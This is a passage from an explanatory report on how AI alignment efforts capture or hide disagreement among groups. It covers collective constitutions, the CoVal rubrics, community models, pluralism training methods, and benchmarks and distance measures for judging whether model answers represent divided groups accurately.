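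None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution, and the researchers say they had no direct way to check. They also warn that their sample was small and entirely American, and they avoid strong claims about the will of the American public.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal critique, describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI. But it points out that the chosen principles govern the model in all cases, even for users who disagreed with some or all of them.

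### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people about answers instead of principles, which avoids some of the problems with abstract wording. About 1,000 people in 19 countries looked at requests for which the best behaviour is a matter of opinion. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. For each request, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions about how to respond.

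OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

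An average agreement of 80 percent could mean that everyone agrees with the ranking four times in five, or that four fifths of people always agree and the rest never do. A single default would suit everyone tolerably well in the first case, but in the second it would fail the same people every time. The figure may also partly reflect something other than the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

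The study focused on preferences that participants shared. In one method, a model looked for patterns in the cases where participants disagreed with the Model Spec ranking, proposed changes to the rules, and kept the proposals that reduced the disagreement. A change can pass that test by satisfying a majority better, even if it makes the rules worse for everyone else. In another method, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the resulting changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

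The 2025 study updated only one default, and OpenAI acknowledged that this left out disagreements among participants. It wrote that these disagreements reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone", and said it wanted to explore them in future research. It raised the possibility of having several defaults based on different values.

### CoVal's full and core rubrics

The same participants had also rated and written criteria for a good answer, which OpenAI researchers used to study the disagreements more closely. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria as a dataset. For each request, participants rated six criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this), and could then add their own. After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests remained.

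The dataset has a full version and a core version. The full version keeps all of these criteria, about 15 per request, including contradictory ones. To make the core version, a language model merged criteria with the same meaning and selected up to four compatible ones with high average ratings, and people reviewed the results. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

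One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. The full version includes one criterion for leaving out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another for explaining the Islamic context. The core version contains neither, so its readers wouldn't know that participants differed on whether to mention religion.

In another case, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. Doing both is hard, although the core version is supposed to contain only compatible criteria. The participants, who included people from Kenya, India and the United States, are also unlikely to have all accepted the second criterion.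 A developer may have good reasons to want a model to affirm it, but shouldn't claim that the participants agreed.

The full version preserves much more of the disagreement, but it has gaps too. Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so nobody knows how many would have supported them. The researchers' scoring method then hides some of the conflict that the data do contain. It gives each criterion a weight of

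average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If nine people rate a criterion +8 and seven rate it −8, the average is +1, the same as if all 16 had rated it +1, so a sharp division counts as mild approval. The second part of the formula favours criteria that many people saw. If two criteria have the same average rating, one that 16 people rated has twice the weight of one that only its author rated.

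### Why the crowd is easier to predict than a person

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether these scores predict what people prefer. They showed 982 people, some of them from the original study, up to 20 requests each from a set of 140. For each request, people ranked three answers, two of them new, and the researchers averaged these rankings into a crowd ranking. Scores from the full version put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd about 75 percent of the time, and scores from the core version did so 76 percent of the time. But the scores predicted which of two answers an individual preferred only slightly more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

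Disagreement among the raters can explain the gap. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 70 percent of people prefer one and 30 percent prefer the other. A score that picks the majority's favourite in 75 percent of pairs will match this share of individual choices:

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

If 70 percent of people prefer one of two answers, a score that always picks the majority's favourite will match only 70 percent of individual choices. If everyone agreed, the score's match with the majority would equal its match with individuals. Real splits vary from one pair of answers to the next, but the same principle applies, so a score that matches the majority on 75 percent of pairs wouldn't necessarily satisfy 75 percent of people.

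The 75 percent may also overstate how well the scores match the crowd, because the test contained little disagreement about values. All three answers were versions of the crowd's favorite from the original study: the answer unchanged, a rewrite that added some of the criteria, and a rewrite for general helpfulness and clarity. For the original four answers, which represented different opinions, the full scores matched the crowd on only 61 percent of pairs and the core scores on 58 percent, even though the crowd included the people who had written the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of figures are difficult to compare because the answers differed in several ways. The lower figures are still the better guide to requests that divide people.

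The full and core scores ordered about 90 percent of pairs the same way. The researchers took this as a sign that the core version preserves most of the information in the full one. It does preserve most of what is needed to predict the average ranking, but it could omit a criterion that matters greatly to a tenth of the participants and hardly change that average.

CoVal is more useful for finding out why people disagree. If two groups rank a pair of answers differently, a developer can look up which criteria they rated differently. Hitzig and colleagues recommend using it this way for contested requests, and reporting separate results for subgroups or for different weightings of the criteria. They add that a low score on such a request does not necessarily mean the model answered badly, because there may be no single preference to match.

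### Constitutions for small communities

A small community might agree on more specific rules than a national sample can. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes trials with three such groups: Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy, Nigerian digital influencers, and the Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Members proposed rules and voted on them in Polis, and the organisers kept those with high support in every opinion group. The system checks each question against the community's constitution, drafts an answer, then evaluates and revises it, without retraining a model.

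Some of the resulting rules were much more concrete than "be respectful". The former prisoners wanted the model to recommend getting legal advice before any contact with a parole officer. They were cautious because therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what their clients say. The Sri Lankan journalists asked for explanations that use local examples and for data protection that complies with Sri Lankan law. A survey of the general public probably would not have produced these rules.

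These constitutions could still give a false impression of unanimity, because a rule that one opinion group strongly opposed would fail. The organisation's account doesn't report which proposals failed or how the votes split. A former prisoner who trusts her parole officer couldn't tell from the constitution whether others in the community felt the same way.

The Collective Intelligence Project admits that many participants hardly used the finished chatbots, partly because they could get what they wanted by giving instructions to an ordinary one. It concluded that shared rules are more useful for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as AI tutors across a school district or software that decides which hospital patients to treat first. That seems right, but it makes the treatment of minorities more important, because a patient who dislikes a triage system can't switch to another one,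 as a chatbot user can.

The organisation also found that people easily agree on values such as fairness but struggle to say how an AI should act on them. It now suggests starting with specific questions that existing models answer badly.

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) took a more hands-on approach. Twelve people from academic networks, in fields ranging from engineering to the humanities, spent about three hours in workshops on how AI research assistants should behave. A group this small can show what kinds of disagreement exist among researchers, but not how common each kind is.

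### A profession that stayed divided

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, kept the questions on which people disagreed. He asked 23 experts, mostly in education and related fields, to rate 48 principles for AI in teaching from 1 (not at all important) to 9 (absolutely important). A principle counted as consensus if at least 70 percent of the experts rated it 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. Twenty-nine principles met this standard and 19 did not.

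The experts agreed on all seven principles about how people learn, including support for critical thinking and tolerance of mistakes, but on none of the four about emotional and aesthetic experience. About 45 percent thought that AI could improve the atmosphere for learning, while about 55 percent had fundamental concerns, for instance about manipulation. Reporting only medians would have made the experts look united on one of these four principles, which concerned acknowledging sensory perceptions. Its median rating was 9, but only 65 percent of the experts rated it 8 or 9.

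Seventeen of the experts then reconsidered some of the disputed principles, with clearer wording and concrete examples. They reached consensus on two more principles, although 88 percent of individual ratings stayed the same. Only one expert wanted the AI to provide emotional support directly. Eight wanted it to recognise stress and refer the student to a human, and eight thought both approaches mattered, depending on the context. The first round had shown that the experts were divided about emotional wellbeing, but not how few wanted an AI to handle it alone.

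Autenrieth also tested which side a model would take. He turned the principles into 144 short scenarios and had GPT-5.1 choose between every pair ten times. Where the experts agreed, the model's preferences largely matched theirs. Where the experts were divided, the model still took consistent positions, for example by giving priority to emotional responsiveness. A school that adopted the model would therefore be taking one side of a professional dispute, probably without knowing it.

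The exact percentages are weak evidence about educators in general, because the panel was very small and Autenrieth chose it for variety. But anyone writing a constitution for an AI tutor could use his results to see which 29 principles to include with some confidence and which others need more discussion.

### Writing the disagreement into the constitution

Two other projects from 2026 try to protect minority views while a constitution is being written. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn people's written reasons and values into principles. Reasons matter because two people can choose the same answer on different grounds. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator preferred the longer of two replies because the shorter one sounded dismissive. A system given only the choice might have inferred that people like detail.

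To represent groups with different values, the researchers used a clustering method that can give a view its own cluster if it appears in as few as three statements. The final step may undo some of this, because it ranks the general principles by how close they are to the centre of all the statements, as a rough substitute for consensus. An unusual value can therefore get its own cluster and still be left out of the constitution. In a survey, participants preferred the resulting constitution to one that a model had inferred from choices alone, and considered it more pluralistic. That is encouraging, but people who read a finished constitution can't see which values it left out.

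Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose recording disagreements in the constitution itself. Each provision would be labelled "settled" if discussion ends without serious objections, "contested" if people still disagree in good faith, or "underdetermined" if the drafters deliberately leave the matter open. A contested provision would have a main wording and one or more minority wordings of equal standing. A note would record who proposed each wording and why, so later readers could check whether the same people keep ending up in the minority. The 2023 experiment could have labelled the order of priority between liberty and the common good as contested.

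To count as contested, a disagreement would have to be about values rather than facts, persist after informed discussion, and come from a constituency rather than scattered individuals. The last condition is a weakness if people define constituencies by social position. Painters may disagree about style copying without dividing by age, income or nationality, and the constitution might then label a rule about painters as settled. Counting groups that share an opinion as constituencies would reduce this risk.

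So far, Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 simulated citizens and a committee of 50. In nearly every run, the constitution stayed at least 90 percent free of harmful provisions until more than 55 percent of citizens were trying to insert them. That result depended on giving developers half the committee's seats and assuming they all acted in good faith. Even when every citizen was honest, the committee recognised only 82 percent of the genuine disagreements citizens reported, because it couldn't keep up with the number of proposals and claims. The simulation also assumed that an honest committee member can tell a genuine disagreement from a false one nine times in ten, which would need to be checked in a trial with real people.

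## Making a model report disagreement when it speaks for a group

Labelling a rule in a constitution as contested helps users only if the model's answers reflect the dispute. A model can have good survey data and still write "artists feel", because people usually talk about groups that way. Developers can give the model a procedure to follow or train it to present a range of views. If the model also acts on people's behalf, it needs a way to decide what to do when they disagree.

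### A procedure for describing a group

Five steps cover most questions about what a group thinks.

1. Name the population and the source. Say who answered, how many, when, and how the researchers found them.
2. Give the known split in numbers, including the people who were undecided.
3. Include sizeable minority views, with the reasons those people give themselves.
4. If nobody has measured the split, say so, and say which views are known to exist.
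5. Don't infer what one person thinks from the group she belongs to.

A practical way to judge whether a minority is sizeable is to ask if leaving out its view would change what the user does, since no fixed percentage fits every case. For example, a studio that needs one willing illustrator should hear about the 5 percent who would say yes. Similarly, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) counts withholding information that "would materially change the user's understanding" as lying by omission.

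The last step matters because even an accurate figure for a group is a poor guide to its individual members. OpenAI's fairness rules make a related distinction. A model may report average test scores by ethnicity and parental education, but it must give the same geometry proof the same mark whether the student is named Mike or Maria.

### The request to copy an artist's style

Suppose a user wants a poster in the style of a living illustrator and asks whether artists would mind. A poor answer might read:

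> Artists generally feel that copying their style takes something from them without permission, so choosing a different look would be more respectful.

This gives no source, presents some artists' opinion as the whole profession's, and then uses it to steer the user. A better answer would be:

> I don't know of a survey that asked artists about style copying, so I can't say how many would mind. Some object because an imitation can replace work they would have been paid for, or because nobody asked them. Others learned by copying and don't mind, and some would agree in return for credit or a fee. In a recent survey, 99 percent of 378 professional visual artists disliked generative AI, but most were recruited through one artist's contacts, and the survey didn't ask about style. I don't know what this illustrator thinks, but she may have said on her website, or you could ask her.

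That is a lot to read for someone making one poster. A shorter answer keeps the most important points: "Artists disagree about this, and I don't know how many object. Has this illustrator said what she allows?" The longer version suits a journalist or a company choosing a policy.

The facts in the answer should stay the same if the user first says she is an illustrator who hates being copied. OpenAI forbids changing the factual part of an answer to suit the user's stated opinion, though the model may acknowledge how she feels.

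### False balance, hedging and hidden majorities

Listing several views can mislead people as badly as giving only one. If 95 of 100 tenants want the heating repaired and an answer gives each group a paragraph, many readers will think the building is evenly split. OpenAI tells its models to give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". It also rules out "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists, so a model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should say yes.

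Acceptance and evidence can conflict, however. Suppose 90 percent of illustrators believe that AI imitations have cut their income, but their tax records show no fall. A model should start with the 90 percent if asked what illustrators believe, but with the records if asked about their income. A view that most artists hold may also be unusual among the general public, so a model has to say whose opinions it is reporting before it can give them the right weight.

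Evasive hedging is a different problem. "Artists hold a range of views" tells the user very little, because the same is true of almost any group on almost any subject. An answer that says the split is unknown is more useful if it also describes the main positions and what the existing surveys asked.

A model can also hide a majority by being too careful. "Some artists object" is true whether 2 percent object or 98 percent do. A model that has learned to avoid generalisations might write "some" every time, and a company that wanted to ignore the objectors could quote it to justify doing so. Where the evidence supports "most" or "nearly all", the answer should use those words and give the figure.

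### Groups that need a united voice

Some groups have good reasons to keep their disagreements private, because revealing them can help whichever side is already stronger. Suppose an illustrators' association demands that a company pay a licence fee of $100 per image, and a third of its members would privately accept $40. If a chatbot tells the company this, the company can reject the demand and sign up the cheaper illustrators one at a time. The others lose their bargaining power, and even the illustrators who sign may get less than the association would have won for them.

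The harm is real, but a bargaining position is a decision, and a model can report it without claiming that every member agrees with it. If members vote 70 to 30 for a demand and then all support it in negotiations, they have agreed on what to do while keeping their own views. A model can say that the association demands $100 and that its members voted for it. It doesn't have to volunteer guesses about what each member would accept, and it shouldn't pass on an internal poll that the association shared in confidence. It can also help the association write a one-sided case, since OpenAI generally allows users to request arguments from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

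But the model shouldn't tell the company that all illustrators agree. If the company asks, and public evidence shows that they don't, an honest answer may weaken the association. But inventing an agreement would attribute to members a position they never chose, and could silence those whom their own leaders already neglect. The model can at least apply the same standard to both sides. If it describes artists as divided but treats publishers as a single bloc, it gives publishers an unfair advantage, since some of them might willingly pay the $100.

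### Acting for people who disagree

An agent can describe a disagreement accurately and still not know what to do about it. Suppose it is assembling an image collection from the work of 100 living painters, of whom 60 would refuse to have their work included and 40 would agree. Treating all 100 alike would wrong either the 60 or the 40.

The agent should first look for permissions that painters have already given, for example in a licence or on a website. A permission covers only what the painter agreed to, so a licence to print a picture in a catalogue doesn't allow a company to train a model on it. The agent can then ask the remaining painters. Suppose none of the 100 has given permission in advance, and when asked, 20 agree, 30 refuse and 50 don't reply. The agent includes only the 20 who agreed. It still misses 20 willing painters who didn't reply, but it uses nobody's work against their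 will.

If there is no time to ask, the agent may be able to rely on an interest that the painters share, such as having the choice. Leaving a painting out usually preserves that choice, because the agent can add it later but can't remove it once the book is printed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe, under September 2025, principles that support this approach. An agent should stay within the scope it has agreed with the user and prefer actions that it can reverse. But if the collection is for a single exhibition, a willing painter who is left out loses the chance for good.

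Sometimes none of these approaches is available. An agent advising a government on copyright can't rely on individual permissions, and the painters may not share a relevant interest if some want a right to be asked and others want a law that lets everyone copy freely. The agent should then say that every option goes against some painters' wishes, explain who would lose under each, and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it. If the agent has to use a default in the meantime, it should describe it as a default, not as "what painters want".

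A model should also be honest about why it refuses a request. A company may have good reasons to stop its model from imitating living artists, and the model can say that it is following the company's rule. If it says instead that artists don't want to be imitated, it uses a false consensus to justify the company's decision.

### What the companies' written rules say

For moral questions, OpenAI tells its models to present relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights. One example is a question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains that many communities value these councils and that some of their rulings have been criticized for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. The rejected answer says that modern courts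 should probably replace them. The approved answer is fairer, but it omits how many Afghans hold each view, so it would not satisfy the second and fourth steps above.

Users and developers can change this default objectivity. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that only an explicit instruction can override it, so that a model's stance doesn't drift with the mood of a conversation. Developers can instruct a chatbot to argue one side, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person using it may not know about the instruction. A record company could therefore offer a chatbot that presents only one view of what musicians want, although OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception.

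The rule on creators requires the model to respect "creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful, and neither users nor developers can override it. In its two examples, the model declines to reproduce a song's lyrics and to bypass a newspaper's paywall. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on an earlier version, objects that these cases are quite different, because lyrics are usually free to read online. Neither example concerns style, and the rule is too general to settle the poster request.

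These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025, mainly to add principles for users under 18, and again in August 2026. Its summaries mention no change on contested views or creators' rights, but both updates included small edits that the summaries don't list. The August update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help with a question such as "Why do all artists hate being copied?", which assumes a consensus. The model should correct that assumption before it explains anything.

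In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives on questions where consensus is lacking.

Writing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and models may generalise from it in unintended ways.

### Combining models of different communities

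Telling a model to include diverse perspectives doesn't work reliably. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) found that such prompts often produced a rigid "on one hand, on the other, therefore" template. The paper's alternative connects a large model to several smaller ones, each trained further on text from a particular community. The standard version has six smaller models, trained on news and social media from the American left, centre and right.

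The system works differently for each kind of pluralism. To present a range of views, every community model comments on the question and the large model combines the comments into one answer. To follow a specified view, the large model picks the comment that fits it best and bases its answer on that. To match how common each view is, the large model reads each comment separately and produces a set of probabilities, d_i, for the possible answers. The system then averages these sets using each community's share of the population, w_i:

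d = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_k d_k

The accuracy of the average depends on the probabilities that go into it. In the hypothetical town of 1,000 artists, 200 were professionals, of whom 70 percent objected to style copying, and about 39 percent of the other 800 objected. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.39, or about 45 percent, which is correct. But if the system treated each community as unanimous, with all the professionals objecting and none of the others, it would report 20 percent. Using a separate model for each community can therefore still hide the disagreement within each one, even when it preserves the differences between them.

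In tests on international opinion surveys, the system's answers were on average 14.9 percent closer to the real distributions than the alternatives' answers. The improvement was 25.8 percent for the United States but only 9.3 percent for Nigeria, probably because the community models were trained on mostly Western text. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures brought the answers closer to surveys from Nigeria and Kenya without making them worse for unrelated countries. Developers could fill other gaps this way if they can find enough text by members of the missing group.

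Many views still disappeared when the large model combined the comments. Only 51.2 percent of the community models' comments showed up in the final answer, and about a third of its sentences contained material that none of those models supplied. With ChatGPT as the large model, the answers covered 29 percent of the values on a reference list, or 38 percent when models for the cultures of different continents were added.

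The method also has a drawback in clear cases. On moral dilemmas, ordinary chat models tended to be too certain when a dilemma was ambiguous, but were rightly certain when it was clear. Feng and colleagues report that their system moved the models towards a middle level of certainty. This improved results overall, but making a model less certain about clear cases moves it slightly towards false balance.

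### Rewarding a model for covering more views

Running seven models for every answer is slow and expensive. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models that could each give several perspectives without being asked. They started from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. After removing duplicates and adding new perspectives, they had 30,781 situations with at least five distinct perspectives each.

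The model first learned from 16,000 sample answers to list its perspectives and then summarise them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a formula scores each one:

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of the reference perspectives that the answer includes. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the answer divided by the number it lists. Format adds up to 0.2 for a consistent layout. (In practice, the first two parts rise in steps up to these maximums.) Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its group, and less likely if it scores below. The adjustment depends on

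(R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Suppose the reference list for style copying has five views: always ask, pay a fee, give credit, copy freely, and avoid only imitations that replace paid work. An answer that gives five different perspectives and covers four of these views scores 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.7. An answer that repeats "always ask" in five wordings covers one view, contains one distinct perspective out of five, and loses its format points for repetition, so it scores 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36.

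A second model calculates coverage by comparing the meanings of sentences. At first it often matched several generated perspectives to the same reference view, so the researchers counted a pair only if each sentence was the other's best match and the two were similar enough. They then removed both sentences from further matching. Without this matching procedure, the trained model's score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

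The uniqueness reward was also necessary. Without it, the model kept lengthening its answers to raise its coverage score, and repeated itself more. But giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage cut the score on the same questions from 54.6 to 43.7.

The table compares the trained models with models that the researchers explicitly asked for several perspectives. For the first score, a separate model estimated the probability that a reference view appears in the answer, and the table gives the average as a percentage. The second score comes from OP-Bench, a different test of how well answers represent people's views on social and political questions.

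| System | Test from the same dataset | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for several views | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, asked for several views | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |

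Training helped both small models. But on OP-Bench, the trained Qwen2.5-3B fell behind every larger system except the untrained Qwen3-8B, and GPT-5.4 came first. So some of the lead on the first test probably came from learning what that dataset's perspectives look like. A model also generated those perspectives as views people might hold, so covering them all wouldn't show that an answer represents any real group's views.

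The way Fu and colleagues prepared their training data could also encourage false balance. They dropped the 247 situations with only one or two distinct perspectives. For another 3,284 with three or four, a language model wrote extra perspectives to bring the total to five, and people reviewed them. Every situation in the training data therefore had at least five perspectives. A model trained this way may produce five views even when a group largely agrees, as tenants might about having their heating repaired.

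The reward also counts each reference perspective equally towards coverage, whether half of all artists hold it or one in fifty does. A developer could add a reward for stating shares that match a named survey, and for saying that the split is unknown when no survey exists. Neither training study tried this, so their methods address the third step of the procedure but not the second or fourth.

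## Testing whether a model represents a divided group accurately

A model that lists five views on style copying may have invented some, left out one that many artists hold, or treated a fringe position as equal to the majority's. An evaluator can test for these errors one at a time, ideally starting with the range of views, then the share of people the model assigns to each, and finally whether naming a group moves the answers towards what its members think. All of these tests need real people's answers for comparison because, as Wang and colleagues found, simulated members' answers are too similar to one another.

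### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani define two measures for the range of views. If H is the set of views that people in the group support and M is the set of views in the model's answer, then

coverage = number of views in both M and H / number of views in H

validity = number of views in both M and H / number of views in M

Suppose artists hold five views on style copying. One model lists four of them and nothing else, so its coverage is 0.8 and its validity is 1. Another lists 20 views, including the five real ones and 15 that no artist holds, so its coverage is 1 but its validity is only 0.25. An evaluator who measured only coverage would prefer the second model, and a developer who trained a model on coverage alone would reward it for guessing.

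Both measures require someone to merge different wordings of the same view and count it once. Language models are unreliable at this. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models overestimate how many viewpoints a set of arguments contains. The models also misread concessions, in which a speaker grants the other side a point before disagreeing. A model might count "I see why illustrators object, but nobody owns a style" as an objection.

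The test's validity also depends on a complete list of the group's real views. If the survey missed a rare view, a model that mentions it will seem to have invented it. The evaluator should ask group members whether any of them hold an unfamiliar view before marking it as invented.

### What OvertonBench found

OvertonBench measures coverage by asking people whether they feel represented. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, which ranged from gun control to whether piracy is theft. For each question, they wrote a short answer, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten other participants' answers.

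The researchers used a method adapted from Polis to group people who had voted alike, and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4. The score is the average share of viewpoints covered, and a weighted version counts each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, the model o4-mini covered two of six viewpoints, so its score was 0.33. Its weighted score was 0.66 because 61 percent of participants held one of those two viewpoints. The other seven models covered none.

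The table shows the scores, statistically adjusted for differences between questions. The last column shows an automated judge's predictions for the political questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 15 political, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.226 |
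| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.292 |

Most of the differences between models are too small to be reliable, but it is clearer that all the models score low. Even a user who read all eight models' answers to each question would find only 69 percent of the viewpoints.

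Neither version of the score is safe to use alone. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.524, higher than every model's score except DeepSeek V3's. Such answers could present a false consensus, so a good weighted score doesn't rule one out.

The unweighted score has the opposite problem, because it can depend on very few people. About 60 participants answered each question, and the algorithm found an average of 9.6 viewpoints per political question and 7.1 per question on the rest. On a question about Russia, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of eight viewpoints. Llama's four accounted for 86 percent of participants, while Claude's four accounted for 7 percent, or about four people, one for each viewpoint.

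The ratings also can't show whether an answer describes other people accurately. An illustrator who objects to copying may feel fully represented by the sentence "all artists object". OvertonBench doesn't measure validity, so an invented position lowers the score only if it makes participants feel less well represented.

Human studies are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict each person's ratings from what that person had written and how they had rated other answers. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between Gemini's predicted scores and the human ones, but they calculated it by replacing one model's human ratings at a time and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by the predicted scores in the paper's table gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Most of the disagreement comes from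 Claude, which people ranked seventh and Gemini ranked first. Without Claude, the correlation is still only 0.68.

Scores for newer models therefore need some caution. On the political questions, Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, but these scores came from the judge model, without any human ratings. Fu and colleagues also used a judge model to score their trained models on this benchmark, which they call OP-Bench. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to narrow down a list of candidates before a human study, which is reasonable if the list stays fairly long.

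### Other comparisons with people

A model may cover fewer views after the user states an opinion. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims and checked how many a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. An evaluator should therefore ask the model about style copying neutrally, then as an illustrator who hates being copied, and then as one who doesn't mind. Reddit's users aren't typical of the general public, so Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform.

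Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that including more perspectives always improves an answer's OvertonBench score, but people may dislike an answer that is longer or makes their opponents' case. Their survey covered 20 political issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration, and asked 7,434 Americans for their positions and whether they approved of AI answers. On average, the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick got more approval from the liberal side, while those of Grok 4.1 did not.

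The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write balanced answers, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent on average. People approved of them nearly as much as answers that took their own side, with a gap of less than 10 percent. However, the study used only issues on which Americans are deeply divided, and approval can't show whether an answer creates false balance where nearly everyone agrees.

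A model can also express nearly the full range of views but get their frequencies wrong. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared human book reviews with reviews by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and smaller open models. Some models mentioned nearly all the topics that people discuss in reviews, but mentioned the rarer ones too seldom. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), the researchers compared the models with equally large samples of human reviews that they had set aside. This is fair because a small sample of people will also miss some rare views.

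### Measuring whether the shares are right

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far a model's shares are from the real ones. If P(y) is the share of people who give answer y and Q(y) is the model's share, then

TV = ½ × the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all answers

The distance is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for its shares to match the people's. It is 0 if the shares match exactly and 1 if the model and the people have no answers in common.

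An evaluator has to calculate the distance for each group as well as for the whole population. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups are equally large, and a model swaps their figures of 80 and 20 percent. The distance is 0 for the whole population but ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6 for each group.

The distance can also be small when a model leaves out a view. In another of their examples, 70 percent of a group choose the first of three answers, 20 percent the second and 10 percent the third, while a model predicts 70, 30 and 0 percent. The distance is ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which looks good, but the model has left out the view of one person in ten. A model that predicts 60, 30 and 10 percent has the same distance and includes all three views. The simplest remedy is to list every view to which the model assigns 0 percent.

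Another measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, partly separates these two cases. It averages how far P and Q each diverge from the midpoint between them, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JS = ½ × sum of P(y) ln(P(y) / M(y)) + ½ × sum of Q(y) ln(Q(y) / M(y))

The result is about 0.040 for the model that drops the third answer and 0.007 for the one that keeps it. But an evaluator can't tell from a single number whose view is missing.

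A model's estimates can also be close to the true figure for every group and still erase the difference between groups. If 50 percent of painters and 60 percent of illustrators object to copying, and the model puts both at 55 percent, it is off by only 5 percentage points for each group but misses the 10-point gap between them. Evaluators should therefore also compare the gap in the model's estimates with the real one.

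Even an accurate model will usually score a distance above zero, because a survey sample rarely matches the whole group exactly. Suppose sculptors are evenly split on a yes-or-no question and a model correctly says 50 percent. If the evaluator compares that answer with a random sample of 40 sculptors, the distance will average about 0.06. A difference of 0.02 between two models in such a test would not show which is more accurate.

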